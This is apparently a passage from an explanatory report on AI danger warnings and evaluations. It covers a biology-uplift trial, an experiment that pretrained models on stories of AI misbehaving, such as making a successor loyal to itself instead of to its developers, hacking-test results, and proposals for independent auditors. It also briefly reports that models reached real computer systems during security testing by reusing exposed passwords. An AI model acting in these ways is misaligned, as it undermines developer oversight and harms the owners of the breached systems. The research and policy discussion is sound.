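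The trial cannot show what later models would do. In 2025 the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at using the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. But both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading, and a model that writes better answers would not necessarily solve that problem.

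The trial isn't a worst case either, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. However, it also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. Repeating the trial with current models would be the best check on current warnings. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Counting completed steps would require fewer people, but steps are a less direct measure of danger.

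### Can writing about dangerous AI make it more dangerous?

Models learn from text about AI as well as from leaked tests. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published in March 2025, DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, suggested that predictions of badly behaved AI could help cause it. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people might learn that AI systems behave this way. Unlike most self-fulfilling warnings, this kind could come true without anyone believing it.

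Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

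They then asked each model to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as making its successor loyal to it instead of to its developers. They had written the artificial documents to match 2,671 of the questions and kept another 1,503 separate. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
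| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Examples of good behaviour had a large effect, which carried over to questions the documents did not cover. The extra stories of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not carry over, raising the rate only to 51%, about what a model would get by picking at random. Filtering helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as warnings, so the experiment does not show that the warnings caused the problem.

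Commercial models go through further training to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues added a simple version of this training, the model that had been given extra stories of bad behaviour behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. However, they found a lasting increase in bad choices when they concentrated the bad examples late in training. The benefit of good examples remained after the further training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

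The models were small and answered two-choice questions, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. A model's answer to such a question may not match what a more capable system would do with access to real tools. Turner himself still calls the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

The experiment gives little reason to stop publishing warnings. A 50,000-word report would make up less than a millionth of the text these models were trained on, whereas the artificial stories made up about a hundredth. Developers worried about the effect can add good examples to their training data, which worked better than filtering and does not require anyone to withhold warnings.

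### How AI evaluation differs from a market

| | Financial markets | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can react | Millions of investors, thousands of banks, regulators | A few leading developers, governments, software makers and attackers |
| Speed of reaction | Often minutes for traders, years for regulators | Usually weeks or months, sometimes before the public hears the result |
| Price | Updated constantly | None for the danger itself |
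| Past disasters | 164 banking crises from 1970 to 2025 | No comparable list of disasters |

Of the four effects a warning can have in finance, averting the harm carries over most easily to AI, because a few developers can add safeguards or delay a release, while a warning about a bubble has to change the behaviour of a great many investors. Averted harm is also easier to trace in AI, because an investigator can ask those few companies what they did and when. Open-weight models are the exception, since nobody can withdraw them after release.

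The opposite effect, in which a warning helps cause the harm, seems weaker in AI, at least through training data, and there is no close equivalent of a bank run. But testing can itself do damage. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security evaluations, mostly using simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

When traders respond to a warning about share prices by selling early, prices can come to reflect the warning, but no market prices the danger of an AI model. AI companies' share prices are a poor substitute, because a more dangerous model may also be more profitable. Without a price for danger, evaluators have one less source of information, but they also avoid the circularity of regulators watching a price that depends on their own decisions.

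Warnings affect the indicators in AI just as they do in finance, and probably more strongly. A developer can retrain the model that evaluators measure, and the evaluators often replace the test, whereas a bank cannot rewrite a country's credit statistics. The effect is also harder to notice in AI because there are no past disasters from which to calculate a test's hit rate, while economists can check whether the credit gap was high before past crises.

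### What would protect the signals

Keeping questions secret is the simplest protection against leaks. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their exam, so a model that does much better on that fifth than on the rest has probably seen some of the published questions. For a model that gets 96% right, chance alone could produce a gap of about four percentage points, and somewhat more because the questions come in groups of similar ones. Outsiders can't spot faults in secret questions, but evaluators could show the questions to a few independent reviewers. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may still see the questions when evaluators send them, so evaluators need to replace hidden tests too.

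Sealed forecasts should work better for AI tests than they did for bubbles, because the result arrives within days or weeks. Before testing a model, an evaluator could seal the number of runs, the token limit, the pass mark and a predicted score. Hong and colleagues did much of this by registering their main measure before the trial began. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI, they lowered the standard for producing the virus to a fifth of the original. They said the materials they supplied had made the original standard too demanding. The change is on record, so readers can judge it.

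It also helps if the people who measure a danger do not also decide what to do about it. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and AISI's later results supported that judgement. This agreement is reassuring about OpenAI's measurements, but it would be a harder test of independence if AISI found a danger that the developer denied.

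AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, but published the results about two weeks after the release. A developer could refuse early access to an evaluator whose conclusions it disliked. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring developers to give access and setting a deadline for the evaluator to publish.

Using several indicators protects against the faults of any one test if different people built them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate set of hacking tests, some on real software and hardware.

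| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These results support AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was a large advance, and the error in AISI's network cannot have affected them. The model failed every challenge in the top category, however, which shows a limit that Zero Energy did not. The difficulty labels are not very reliable, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. A reader who had seen only one of the two evaluations would have been too alarmed or too relaxed about the hardest targets.

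Outside auditors could check how developers use all these results. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December. How much this helps will depend on what the auditors may see and publish. They would be most useful if they could inspect every test run, including unreported ones, and compare each model with the thresholds that applied before any recent change. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A fixed term or a right to report disagreements publicly would partly offset this. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to begin without them.
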